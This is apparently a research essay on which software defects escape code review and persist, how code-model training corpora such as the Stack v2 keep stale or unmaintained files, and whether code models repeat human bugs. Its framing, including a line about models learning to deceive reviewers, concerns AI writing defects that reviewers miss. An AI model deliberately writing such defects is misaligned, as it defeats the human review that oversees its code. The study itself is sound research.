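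The disagreement about defect type is harder to resolve. It arises partly because the studies categorize defects differently. Alexopoulos and colleagues put null dereferences, memory leaks, buffer overflows and uses of freed memory into a single group, so they could not have seen most of the contrasts in Qu's table. But they put concurrency errors, which include race conditions, in a separate group. In the kernel, these lasted 1,905 days on average, only 8 percent longer than the memory group. In Qu's data, race conditions last about 85 percent longer than the corresponding memory bugs pooled together.

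Qu's result may also be an effect of pooling. She did not compare bug types within subsystems, and race conditions might be more common in parts of the kernel where all bugs last a long time. That would be a smaller version of the mistake that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in earlier work. Until somebody repeats the comparison within each subsystem, the evidence that some types of bug last longer is weak. There is much stronger evidence that individual bugs differ in how long they last, which is the claim the selection hypothesis depends on.

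### Where escaped defects are found

In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) looked for differences other than type between 7,128 defects that surfaced after a release and 7,128 that developers caught before release in the same C, C++ and Java projects. They classified the defects mainly from the bug reports. A report with "steps to reproduce" suggests that a user of the released software found the defect, while one that mentions a failing test suggests that a developer did. When the researchers checked 400 classifications by hand, 12 were wrong.

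Of the properties they measured, the age of the affected function separated the groups most. The difference is given as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random member of one group exceeds a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. In C and C++ it was 0.63, which means the post-release defect was in the older function in about 81 of 100 random pairs. In Java it was 0.39, or about 69 pairs in 100. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because code has to be in use for a while before users can complain about it.

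The weaker results may be more informative. The groups hardly differed in the length and complexity of the function. They were also similar in how predictable the code was under a simple statistical model of ordinary code, so there is no sign here that escaped defects sit in especially normal-looking functions. In Java, escaped defects were more common in files that fewer people had worked on, which again suggests a lack of attention.

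Severity doesn't seem to determine how long a defect survives either. Among 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities, Przymus and colleagues found almost no association between the official severity score and the time to a fix.

### AI audits and the oldest bugs

The steady rates that Beale measured ended around the start of 2026. By the third quarter, kernel developers were fixing code more than six months old at about three times the normal rate for its age, after a correction for more complete tagging. Fixes to code more than five years old rose from about 250 a month to about 1,400. The median age of a vulnerability when it was fixed rose from a little over three years to 4.9, and the share more than ten years old rose from about 16 percent to 25 percent.

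Beale sees strong circumstantial evidence, but not proof, that AI-assisted discovery is the cause. The kernel adopted guidance for AI coding assistants in January 2026, and contributors declared some AI involvement in 30 percent of the third quarter's fixes to older code. Beale treats that share as a minimum, because many contributors used AI without declaring it. First-time contributors wrote 3,149 of the quarter's fixes to older code, compared with 258 in the last quarter of 2025.

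The increase was also larger for older code, which bears on the selection hypothesis. Between April and September, ordinary commits one to four years old received two and a half to three times the usual number of fixes, while those five to ten years old received roughly four to six times the usual number. A tool that made every bug proportionally easier to find would have increased fixes by the same factor at every age. Beale suggests that the new methods help most with the bugs people are worst at finding, which are the ones that remain in old code. Researchers may also have pointed their tools at old code, or tagging may have improved more for old bugs than for new ones.

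Paina and colleagues had ten models search their 20 snapshots, and the best run found only 20.8 percent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Most of the other findings were real bugs too. A panel of AI judges, which the researchers checked against human grading, confirmed about 85 percent of a sample of findings. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the real bugs the models reported would still be unfixed ten years later.

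Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 18.5 percent of the bugs the models found and 9.9 percent of those maintainers fixed. Bloch's overflowing midpoint would probably belong in that category. Maintainers more often fixed missing support for some kind of input, which users notice when a feature fails. Paina and colleagues think models are better at spotting logic errors that make a program subtly wrong, while people find the bugs that visibly interfere with what they are doing. The models were no more likely to find bugs that maintainers fixed early than bugs they fixed late.

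That last result suggests how audits could change a snapshot. Suppose audits in the worked example raise every defect's discovery rate by one per year, and maintainers fix whatever the audits find. The mean lifetime of noticeable defects falls from 3 months to 2.4, and that of subtle ones from 4 years to less than 10 months. Once defect counts level off again, a snapshot contains 16 noticeable and about 14 subtle defects. The subtle share drops from 78 percent to 47, because adding the same amount to every discovery rate shortens lifetimes most for the defects people were slowest to find.

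The kernel has not reached that point. Beale found no age group in which the rate of fixes had peaked, and nobody knows how many old bugs remain. Newer code may also be getting less attention. The rate at which fixes needed another fix within their first month fell from 275 per thousand a year in 2025 to 133 in the middle of 2026, because the number of these corrections stayed at roughly 30 a month while the number of fixes doubled and then tripled. The fixes may have become better or easier. But if the people who used to catch fresh mistakes are busy with old ones, noticeable defects will now stay in the code longer, and subtle defects will make up a smaller share of those that remain. Beale expects follow-up data from 2027 to show which explanation is right.

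## Which defects code reviewers miss

A defect's lifetime shows how long people took to find and fix it, but not whether a reviewer could have seen it in the original change. Finding that out requires counting the defects reviewers missed as well as the ones they caught. Records of real reviews usually include only the caught defects, but researchers can count both by planting defects in a change and asking people to review it.

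*Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers only vulnerable changes that reviewers caught, 413 among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2 percent of the 97,347 pull requests Firefox merged between May 2019 and January 2025 introduced new bugs despite review and testing, but this figure excludes bugs caught before merging.

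A list of missed bugs can also give the wrong idea of what reviewers are bad at. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) sorts 187 bugs that people reported after a merge in 28 GitHub projects, and about half are semantic bugs, in which the program's logic doesn't do what its author intended. Semantic bugs may top the list simply because they are the most common kind. When Hirsch and Hofer (2021) asked 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed, in *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, 70 percent of the bugs were semantic.

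### Catches and misses in Chromium OS

For *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) collected reviews that caught security defects and reviews that missed them from Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops. To find catches, they searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for 105 words such as "race", "overflow" and "unsafe". They kept the 516 reviews in which the code looked vulnerable and its author had accepted the reviewer's point, for instance by replying "Good catch" or changing the code. To find misses, they took 239 security defects that developers had fixed later, traced them to the commits that introduced them, and found the 374 reviews that had approved those commits.

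The catch rate can't be calculated from these counts. The 516 make up 58 percent of the total of 890, but a longer list of search words would have raised that share, and a more complete bug tracker would have lowered it. Medical researchers who compare a group of patients with a group of healthy people can't use the sizes of the groups to work out how common the disease is, but they can compare the groups' habits. Similarly, the Chromium OS data can show that reviewers miss one type of defect more than another, if the search was equally thorough for both types.

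| Type of defect | Caught | Missed | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 | 12% |
| Wrong calculation | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 | 28% |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 95% |

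The records contain about seven caught races for every missed one, but only one caught use after release for every 21 missed. The odds that reviewers catch a defect are therefore about 150 times higher for races than for uses after release.

However, the search covered some types of defect better than others. The 105 search words include "race" and "racy" but not "free" or "validate". A comment warning that the program might use memory it had already freed would appear in the data only if it also contained a listed word, such as "crash" or "dangling". This probably explains only a small part of the difference. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) added "use-after-free" to the list, searched the reviews of four other projects, and still found only eight such defects among the 539 that reviewers had raised.

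The perfect score for dangerous functions looks more doubtful. These are functions such as C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. If a reviewer missed a call to one, the bug report would probably describe the memory error it caused, so the miss would count under a different type.

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers are good at catching defects that a few lines of code can reveal, such as a wrong buffer size. They are bad at catching defects that require running the code or knowing how distant parts of the program treat the same object. Race conditions don't fit this explanation very well, because they often involve code in several places. Paul and colleagues infer that Chromium OS developers are good at writing concurrent programs.

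They also fitted a statistical model to see when reviewers were more likely to catch a defect. The odds of a catch were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 82 percent. Perhaps reviewers are more careful when they know something has gone wrong. Reviewers were also more likely to catch a defect when they had often reviewed the same file before, and when the review took longer.

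The number of directories a change touched was the best single predictor of a miss, and each additional directory lowered the odds of a catch by about 24%. Reviewers who had done many reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch a defect, possibly because they were tired or in a hurry. Adding more reviewers made no significant difference. Misses were also more common in files with long commit histories, which tend to be long files. These files aren't neglected, so lack of attention can't be the whole reason defects get through.

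### Experiments with planted defects

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working programmers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The code did not properly check what the user typed in. In the version shown to 80 of the reviewers, this allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. In the version shown to the other 66, it allowed an employee to buy a negative number of holiday days and so receive money instead of paying.

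Both flaws come from the same mistake and have simple fixes, but 52 of the 80 reviewers (65 percent) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 (21 percent) found the negative number of holidays. Unlike the negative number, SQL injection is a well-known textbook example. Reviewers who spotted it often said they knew the pattern, and one called it "literally school example of SQL Injection".

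The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and offered those who had missed it a second look. Another 13 people found the injection and 7 found the negative number. The remaining 60 never found the flaw in their version.

A follow-up study, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), varied the instructions from the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote private user data to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers learned to defeat long ago.

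With no special instructions, 1 of 33 reviewers found the logging flaw, and 7 found the MD5 flaw. The reviewer who found the logging flaw worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of flaw. Of 41 reviewers asked to look for security problems, 19 found the logging flaw and 25 found the MD5 flaw. Two other groups were given the same request and a checklist, which had 22 items for one group and 7 items chosen to suit this code for the other. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws, but neither improved the results significantly.

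Ordinary reviews probably resemble those by the group without instructions. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 about how they review code, and most didn't mention security until the researchers brought it up.

The order of the files can also affect what reviewers find. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of file order in *First Come First Served*. Their 106 participants reviewed five short Java files containing two planted defects. One was a corner case, meaning an error at the edge of a rule, in which the code denied level 2 customers a discount meant for membership levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge British customers twice the correct shipping cost.

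In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 34 of 56 reviewers found a corner-case defect when its file came first, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. Reviewers also found a missing `break` more often when its file came first, but that difference was smaller and could easily be chance. On average, reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most didn't think position had affected their results. The researchers also looked at 219,476 real pull requests, where files further down the list tended to receive fewer comments.

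The next table shows how much the catch rate for the same defect changed with the conditions of the review.

| Planted defect | Worse conditions | Better conditions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% | Warning and second look |
| Negative number of days | 21% | 32% | Warning and second look |
| Private data in a log | 3% | 46% | Request to look for security problems |
| MD5 for passwords | 21% | 61% | Request to look for security problems |
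| Corner case in a discount | 36% | 61% | File came first, not last |
| Missing `break` | 43% | 52% | File came first, not last |

These differences suggest that whether reviewers notice a defect depends on more than the defect itself. Only 3 percent of reviewers found the logging flaw without guidance, but nearly half found it when they knew what sort of problem to look for. Some defects may therefore get through review because nobody was looking for them, rather than because they look like correct code. If a corner case survives because its file name begins with W, a model trained on the code can learn nothing from it about deceiving reviewers.

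The absolute numbers are less reliable than the differences between them. The researchers tested the defects beforehand and chose ones that were neither trivial nor nearly impossible to find, so the rates partly reflect their choices. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with no stake in it, and most people who opened the experiments' web pages never finished. The code changes were short and self-contained, so the experiments left out defects that a reviewer can find only by knowing the rest of the program. In Chromium OS, those were among the defects that reviewers missed most.

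In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, thirty hired developers searched a small but complete web application for security problems. None of them found all seven known vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a high catch rate can partly reflect a willingness to flag anything suspicious.

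### How far review alone can change the mix

The experiments also provide a rough check on the worked example, where review multiplied the ratio of subtle to noticeable defects by 2.25. In the holiday experiment, reviewers missed 35 percent of the SQL injections and 79 percent of the negative numbers. If programmers wrote equal numbers of both, about 2.25 times as many of the negative numbers would get past one reviewer. The close match is a coincidence, but the result suggests that the invented figures were reasonable.

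A single review could hardly change the mix much more than this, because reviewers also miss many ordinary defects. The corner case and the missing `break` each got past about half of the reviewers, as did a corner-case bug that Braz and colleagues added to the holiday code. Even a defect that no reviewer ever notices can only double its share relative to defects like these. A second, equally able reviewer working independently would square the factor, turning 2 into 4 and 2.25 into about 5.

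Later repair caused most of the skew in the worked example, but only because the defects that reviewers missed were also the ones that stayed in the code.

### Do the defects that reviewers miss last longer?

One way to test this is to compare the Chromium OS records with the lifetimes of the Linux kernel bugs that Qu collected. The categories match only roughly. For instance, the row for wrong calculations uses the kernel's integer overflows.

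| Type of defect | Missed share, Chromium OS records | Mean lifetime, Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Race condition | 12% | 5.1 years |
| Wrong calculation | 21% | 3.9 years |
| Use after release | 95% | 3.2 years |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 28% | 3.1 years |
| Failure to release a resource | 5% | 3.1 years |

The two columns show practically no relationship between how often reviewers miss a type of defect and how long it lasts. The clearest mismatch is race conditions, which last longest even though reviewers seem good at catching them.

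Reviewers on other projects also notice many race conditions. Yu and colleagues studied two parts of OpenStack, which runs cloud services, and two parts of Qt, a toolkit for building graphical applications. Of the 539 security defects that reviewers raised there between 2017 and 2022, 210 (39 percent) were race conditions. Crashes were the next most common, with 123.

That 39 percent doesn't show that reviewers are good at spotting races, because nobody knows how many they missed. The record would look the same whether reviewers noticed 70 percent of 300 races written during those years or 10 percent of 2,100.

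The Chromium OS data include only the misses that somebody found later, so long-lasting types of defect may have many misses not yet found. Races in the kernel last 5.1 years on average. If races in Chromium OS last as long, with a constant discovery rate, and developers merged them evenly over the eight years of reviews, about half would still have been undiscovered at the end. The number of missed races would then rise from the ten known to about twenty, and the missed share would rise from 12 percent to 22 percent. Races would still look easier to catch than most other types.

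Combining a catch rate from one project with a lifetime from another is also risky. Races in kernel code, which is written in C and runs on many processors at once, may be much harder to see than those in a Qt application. Chromium OS reviewers may also be unusually good at catching this type of defect, as Paul and colleagues think.

More fundamentally, the comparison uses types of defect, while the selection hypothesis is about individual defects. Two neighbouring lines that update a shared counter without a lock contain a race that many reviewers would recognise. Another race might arise because two functions in different files guard the same data with different locks, and might cause failures only under heavy load. If reviewers catch the first sort and miss the second, they can have a high catch rate for races even though the races that get through last for years. The hypothesis predicts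 this pattern, so the table doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does count against the simpler idea that the long-lived types are the ones reviewers can't see.

Reviewers also notice some of the defects that survive review. Developers resolved only 135 of the 210 races that reviewers raised in OpenStack and Qt. Yu and colleagues could find a reason for 97 of the unresolved defects of all the types they studied. The most common reason was that the defect wasn't worth fixing at the time (44), followed by disagreement between author and reviewer (33). Some of the disputed defects may not have been real. But others presumably went into the code after a reviewer had pointed them out, and a model that learned to write those would be learning errors that reviewers notice.

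Races may also stay in code for reasons unrelated to review. In Hirsch and Hofer's survey, concurrency and memory bugs were less common than semantic bugs but took longer to debug. A race could remain for months after users start complaining about it, while programmers look for its cause.

### Hard to see, or in code that seldom runs

How long a defect lasts depends partly on how often the code runs under conditions that trigger the error. That frequency can vary independently of how easily a reviewer sees the defect.

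| | Triggered often | Triggered rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | The crash at the end of the list in the binary search | A missing `break` for British orders in a shop with no British customers |
| Hard to see | A memory leak that brings down a busy server | The midpoint overflow |

Only the two defects in the right-hand column are likely to last for years, and one of them is easy to see. The nineteen-year-old netfilter leak may also be easy to see.

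Repair adds to the skew only if the defects that reviewers overlook also tend to be the ones that users rarely trigger. This may be true of defects that appear only with unusual input, since reviewers and users can miss them for the same reason. A reviewer who reads the midpoint calculation thinks of a list of ordinary size, and users supply lists of ordinary size. Likewise, an honest employee never requests a negative number of days of holiday. Poor input checking accounted for the largest number of recorded misses in Chromium OS, which fits this explanation, although no one has compared those misses with how long the defects survived.

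Use-after-release defects could be very hard to see in review and still disappear quickly from a well-tested project. Reviewers struggle to follow an object through distant parts of a program, but a program that uses freed memory may crash, and a fuzzer can trigger that crash without anyone tracing the object.

Researchers could test this directly by showing reviewers the changes that introduced defects with known lifetimes, then checking whether the defects they miss are the ones that lasted longest. They would need to compare defects in code that runs about equally often. Otherwise, a link between misses and lifetimes might only show that reviewers are worse at reading obscure code.

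Researchers have already tried part of this design on AI reviewers. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI agents reviewed 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. On average, they caught 73 percent of the memory errors, which include the use of freed memory, but only 52 percent of the logic errors. There were too few race conditions to judge. Human reviewers might do better or worse, but they could review the same changes, since the typical one touched only four files and 173 lines.

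## What training corpora keep from version histories

Review and repair can influence a code model only if its training corpus contains reviewed and repaired code. The Stack v2, a public corpus built for the StarCoder2 family of code models, is a good place to check. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built, and *UltraData-Code* (2026) reports that other public corpora use much the same steps.

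### Building the Stack v2

Lozhkov and colleagues took only the latest commit on the main branch of every GitHub repository in the September 2023 records of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. If several repositories had identical contents, they kept one. That removed any fork (a copy of a repository made in order to change it) whose latest contents still matched the original's.

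They then excluded code with a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. The Linux kernel has such a licence, so most of its code should be missing from the corpus, including the long-lived bugs that Qu and Beale studied. Code with no licence stayed in, so the corpus could still contain kernel files that someone had copied without the licence.

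The quality filters removed files with very long lines, few letters, large blocks of encoded data, or a note near the top marking the file as program-generated. A virus scanner removed another 59,442 of 654 million files. Nothing checked whether the code worked or whether anyone maintained it, so both defects in the binary search function would have passed.

Lozhkov and colleagues removed near-duplicates by grouping files that shared roughly 70 percent of their five-token sequences (tokens are the words, symbols and word fragments that a model reads) and keeping one file from each group. They preferred files from repositories with more stars (users' bookmarks) and forks, and used the commit date only to break ties. A one-line bug fix hardly changes the overlap, so the faulty and corrected versions of a file will usually fall into the same group, and only one will be kept.

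Choosing by stars probably keeps the corrected version in most cases, because the original project tends to be better known than a project with an outdated copy. But if an application with 50,000 stars includes a three-year-old copy of a library with 2,000 stars, the rule keeps the application's old copy and discards the library's corrected file.

Lozhkov and colleagues also added 19.5 billion tokens of pull requests and 11 billion tokens of issues, where users report and discuss bugs. The largest StarCoder2 model was trained on these and 775 billion tokens of code. The pull requests include reviewers' comments and the author's later revisions, so they show some of the defects that reviewers caught. But they make up only about 2 percent of the training data, and a repository with more than 1,000 pull requests contributed about 100. This cap made the data more varied but reduced the influence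 of the projects with the most reviewing.

The Stack v3 has no pull requests, issues or history. Hugging Face downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars, and chose among near-duplicates by stars, forks, licence and repository age, so a file's date no longer affects which copy is kept. DeepLearning.AI notes in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* that a 2025 crawl of GitHub also includes a substantial amount of code that AI models wrote or helped to write. If models write defects that reviewers miss, some of those defects are already in the training data for later models.

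### What AI companies disclose

Developers of the leading models publish much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and lists source code among the contents of other public datasets. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says it crawled the web from March 2024 to July 2026 and that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web data, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

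These descriptions are too general to show whether a model learned from snapshots, pull requests or whole histories. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code. It notes that a model's output cannot be reliably traced to its training data when the sources are undisclosed. Applying evidence from public corpora to the leading models therefore means assuming that the companies choose code in a similar way.

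### Matching the corpus to public history

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how much of the Stack v2 was out of date. Git identifies each version of a file by a hash calculated from its contents. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up these hashes in World of Code, a research collection that covers nearly all public version histories. World of Code held more than 26 billion file versions, about 45 times as many as the Stack v2.

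For each match, they could see whether a commit in any public project had replaced that exact version with a newer one. They counted the change as a bug fix if the commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error". They estimated most of the figures from a random sample of one in every 128 file versions. The right-hand column covers a smaller training set with 17 main programming languages, after filtering and the removal of near-duplicates.

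| | Full corpus | Cleaned corpus |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 583 million | 87 million |
| Have a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Bug fixes, as a share of those updates | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Never modified after creation | 58% | 53% |

About 3 percent of the files in the full corpus, and 1.5 percent of those in the cleaned one, had a bug fix that the corpus builders could have used (the second row multiplied by the third). In the cleaned corpus, 19,944 files, or about one in 4,400, had a newer version that fixed a known vulnerability. Those fixes mentioned 6,947 different CVE numbers. The file count leaves out vulnerability fixes that didn't mention a CVE number.

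The bug-fix figures are approximate. When Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the commits by hand, three were not clearly bug fixes, and the search also missed fixes described in other words. Comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning, because the cleaned corpus should have been part of the full one, but the two lists of files overlapped by only 26 percent.

Even a corpus of latest commits contains old file versions. The main reason is probably copying, since a file pasted into another project doesn't automatically receive later corrections. About 15 percent of the file versions in the full corpus appeared in more than one public project. The median update dated from June 2020, so many of these files had been out of date for more than three years when Lozhkov and colleagues collected them.

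### Which defects stale copies bring back

A stale copy is a copy of a file that still has a defect fixed in another version. The earlier example of a project in a steady state suggests that the defects stale copies bring back are not mostly noticeable ones, even though people find noticeable defects first.

Suppose people copy that project at random times and never update their copies. Each copy contains the defects present on the day it was made, on average 20 noticeable and 72 subtle ones. The original project's maintainers will eventually fix all 92, but the copies will keep them. Stale copies therefore bring back defects that people have found, but mainly ones that took a long time to find.

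Removing near-duplicates eliminates most copies of a file, so it matters which one the builders keep. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, studied this choice by running the deduplication script from BigCode, the collaboration behind the Stack v2, on every version of every file in 306 active repositories. The script ignores dates, and it kept the current version of only 52 percent of the files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised this to 94 percent.

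If the script treats 30 versions of a file as one group, and a bug lasts from the first version until a fix in version 22, a version picked at random has a 70 percent chance of containing the bug. If the fix comes in version 2, the chance is about 3 percent. Random selection therefore also favours long-lived defects. Chopra knows of no published corpus that removes duplicates across versions in this way, so for now this is a problem for future builders to avoid.

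### Files that nobody repaired

The 58 percent of files that nobody ever modified are a bigger problem for the selection hypothesis. Jahanshahi and Mockus think most of them saw little or no use, because the first version of heavily used code is rarely free of errors. They didn't test this. Some of the files may have been new, or short and correct. Others were probably not programs, since the corpus also includes web pages and documentation.

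A file that nobody reviewed or repaired, however, still has noticeable and subtle defects in the proportions in which its author wrote them. In the worked example, the project had 2,000 noticeable and 200 subtle defects after ten years without review or repair, so only 9 percent were subtle. Unmaintained files also contain many more defects than maintained ones, so a small amount of unmaintained code can contribute more defects to a corpus than a large amount of maintained code.

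The next table mixes the two kinds of code, keeping the total the same size as one such project.

| Unmaintained share of the code | Noticeable | Subtle | Subtle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 66 | 77% |
| 2.5% | 70 | 69 | 50% |
| 10% | 218 | 79 | 27% |
| 58% | 1,168 | 144 | 11% |

The last row uses the share of never-modified files, which may differ from the share of unmaintained code. The result also depends on how carefully developers test unmaintained code. If they removed 90 percent of its noticeable defects before publishing, the subtle share in the last row would be 54 percent rather than 11.

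Large public corpora contain a lot of code that few people have read. Of the first ten repositories in the Stack v3's public preview, only one has more than 16 commits; a navigation-bar exercise has five and a calculator has three. Chopra drew his sample from a list of 122,189 active repositories in eight languages, each with a permissive licence, at least 10 stars and at least 200 commits, whereas the Stack v3 training set contains 173 million repositories. Active projects are usually much larger, so they will make up a far higher share of the code than of the repositories, but their share of the code would have to be very high to preserve the skew in this example.

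A mixed corpus could still teach the skew if the model learned to distinguish the two kinds of code. Lozhkov and colleagues kept each repository's files together and, half the time, put the repository's name and the file paths before the code. A model might learn from such clues that a project with tests and careful documentation rarely contains obvious crashes. It might then imitate the defects of maintained code, rather than the average defects of the corpus, when asked to extend a similar project.

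### Replacing old files with corrected ones

Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend replacing outdated files with their newer versions, which anyone with access to the version histories can do automatically. To see how this changes the mix of defects, suppose a corpus contains a year-old copy of the steady-state project. Maintainers have since found and fixed nearly all of the copy's 20 noticeable defects and 16 of its 72 subtle ones.

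| Files in the corpus | Noticeable | Subtle | Subtle share | Already found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a year ago | 20 | 72 | 78% | 36 |
| Same files with a year of fixes | 0 | 56 | 99% | 0 |
| Current project, including new code | 20 | 72 | 78% | 0 |

Applying only the fixes reduces the number of defects by 39 percent. The remaining defects are all undiscovered, and nearly all are subtle. A model trained on the corrected files would have fewer defects to copy, but a larger share of them would be subtle, which may also make them hard for reviewers to see.

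Updating to the current version also brings in new code with new defects. In a steady state, these exactly replace the defects that maintainers have fixed, so neither the total number of defects nor the share that are subtle changes. Real updates fall between this case and one where updates only fix defects, because some newer versions contain only a fix and others also add features. Either way, the effect on a whole corpus would be modest if only about 3 percent of its files have a bug fix in a newer version.

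Leaving out unmaintained projects would change the mix much more. In the earlier table, going from 58 percent unmaintained code to none reduces the number of defects from about 1,300 to 86 and raises the share that are subtle from 11 to 77 percent. Jahanshahi and Mockus advise builders to favour files that people have modified several times, which would be a step in this direction. Other builders select for structure. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, keeps a repository only if at least 20 percent of its code files import another file from the same repository. This probably removes many small exercises, but it does not directly select for maintenance.

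The selection hypothesis may therefore fit carefully curated corpora better than indiscriminate ones. Curation removes so many of the noticeable defects that it should still improve the model's code overall, if the model copies what it sees.

### Training on changes

Some training corpora include the changes themselves, so that a model can learn how programmers edit code. According to Chopra, the CommitPack dataset contains the file before and after each of 57.7 million commits. Two other projects turn pull requests into training data. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes 68.6 billion tokens made from about 10 million pull requests, including 4 million from the 10,000 repositories with the most stars. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) filters 16.4 million pull requests down to 2 million, with no more than 2,000 from any one repository.

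How training uses a change matters as much as whether the corpus contains it. A model trained on a snapshot learns to predict every line, including a midpoint calculation that can overflow if the file contains one. With a bug fix, developers can instead give the model the faulty version as input and train it to predict only the correction, so it learns to remove the overflow. But if the model is also trained to predict the faulty version, it still learns to write the defect.

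Changes can correct only the defects that somebody has found. In the worked example, reviewers catch 120 noticeable and 2 subtle defects each year, and maintainers later fix another 80 noticeable and 18 subtle ones. A corpus that recorded all these corrections would contain ten times as many for noticeable defects as for subtle ones. This could strengthen the skew in what the model writes, because the model would get far more training in avoiding the errors people already notice.

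Ten years of changes in the steady-state project would include fixes for about 200 subtle defects, while the code would still contain only 72. A model trained on those changes would see most of the subtle defects with their fixes. A snapshot shows corrected code with no sign that it was ever wrong. Whether training on changes strengthens or weakens the skew depends on how well a model generalises from a few examples of each kind of mistake, which counting the examples can't show.

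In the typical repository that Chopra measured, about nine tenths of a changed file's text already existed before the commit. If the training data includes the whole file before and after a fix, any undiscovered defects in the rest of the file appear twice, and training teaches the model to copy them. The training data for the original StarCoder model avoided much of this by including only the change and up to 32 lines around it in 80 percent of cases.

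Full histories repeat corrections as well as faults. Chopra traced 2,229 fixes from 12 Python projects in SWE-bench, a test of how well AI systems fix real bugs. The corrected lines reappeared in a median of 18 later versions of the files. Training on the full history would expose a model to the right code far more often than the wrong code if the bug was fixed early, and far less often if it lasted most of the file's life.

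## Whether code models reproduce the defects in their training data

A code model could pick up the overflowing midpoint from its training data in several ways. If enough files contain the same faulty binary search, the model may memorise the line and repeat it word for word. It may instead learn the underlying habit of averaging two integers by adding them and halving the sum, and use it in programs unrelated to searching. Because it is trained to predict what comes next, it may also continue a carelessly written file with more careless code, even if it writes sound code elsewhere.

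The selection hypothesis depends mostly on the habit, because people usually ask models for new code. There is some evidence that models pick up faulty habits. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes cases in which Codex, an early OpenAI code model, chose the wrong algorithm for a task, apparently because names in the task usually appeared with a different algorithm in its training data.

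There is weaker evidence that careless surrounding code leads models to write careless code. *SoK* (2025) took 200 functions with known vulnerabilities and showed models either the vulnerable or the patched version before they wrote code. Models that saw the patched version reproduced the vulnerabilities no less often. This was a mild test, though, because a patched function may differ from the vulnerable one by a single line, and a whole file of sloppy code would be a stronger cue.

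### Completing lines that programmers once got wrong

Most of the research tests whether models repeat particular historical bugs. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, used a collection of bugs from popular Java projects, each confined to one statement and matching one of 16 patterns, such as a call to the wrong method. Such bugs occur about once every 1,600 lines. After removing duplicates and any fix that also changed something else, they had 16,899 bug–fix pairs. They gave each model the code before each faulty statement and checked whether it continued with the bug, the fix or something else.

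| Model | Wrote the bug | Wrote the fix | Wrote neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion parameters | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex, larger version | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

A model can have such a ratio and still get most lines right, because the test includes only places where a programmer made a mistake, and such places tend to be misleading. Suppose a project has 1,000 ordinary places where programmers write the wrong line 0.5 percent of the time, and 20 misleading ones where they do so 90 percent of the time. They will make about 23 mistakes, 18 of them in the misleading places. A model that imitated these programmers perfectly would be wrong only 2.3 percent of the time across all 1,020 places. But if researchers tested it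 on just the 23 places where the programmers made mistakes, it would write the bug about 16 times and the correct line about 7 times.

A two-to-one ratio is therefore consistent with a model that makes human mistakes as often as people do. But it does show that models tend to make the same mistakes as people in the same places.

The models also lacked information that the person who fixed the bug had. When Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically generated comment describing the corrected code, the larger Codex wrote 5,149 fixes, more than twice as many as before. Such a comment partly gives away the answer. But even a comment generated from the faulty code raised the number of fixes by 71 percent, while bugs rose by 36 percent. (In the other two model families, misleading comments reduced the number of fixes.)

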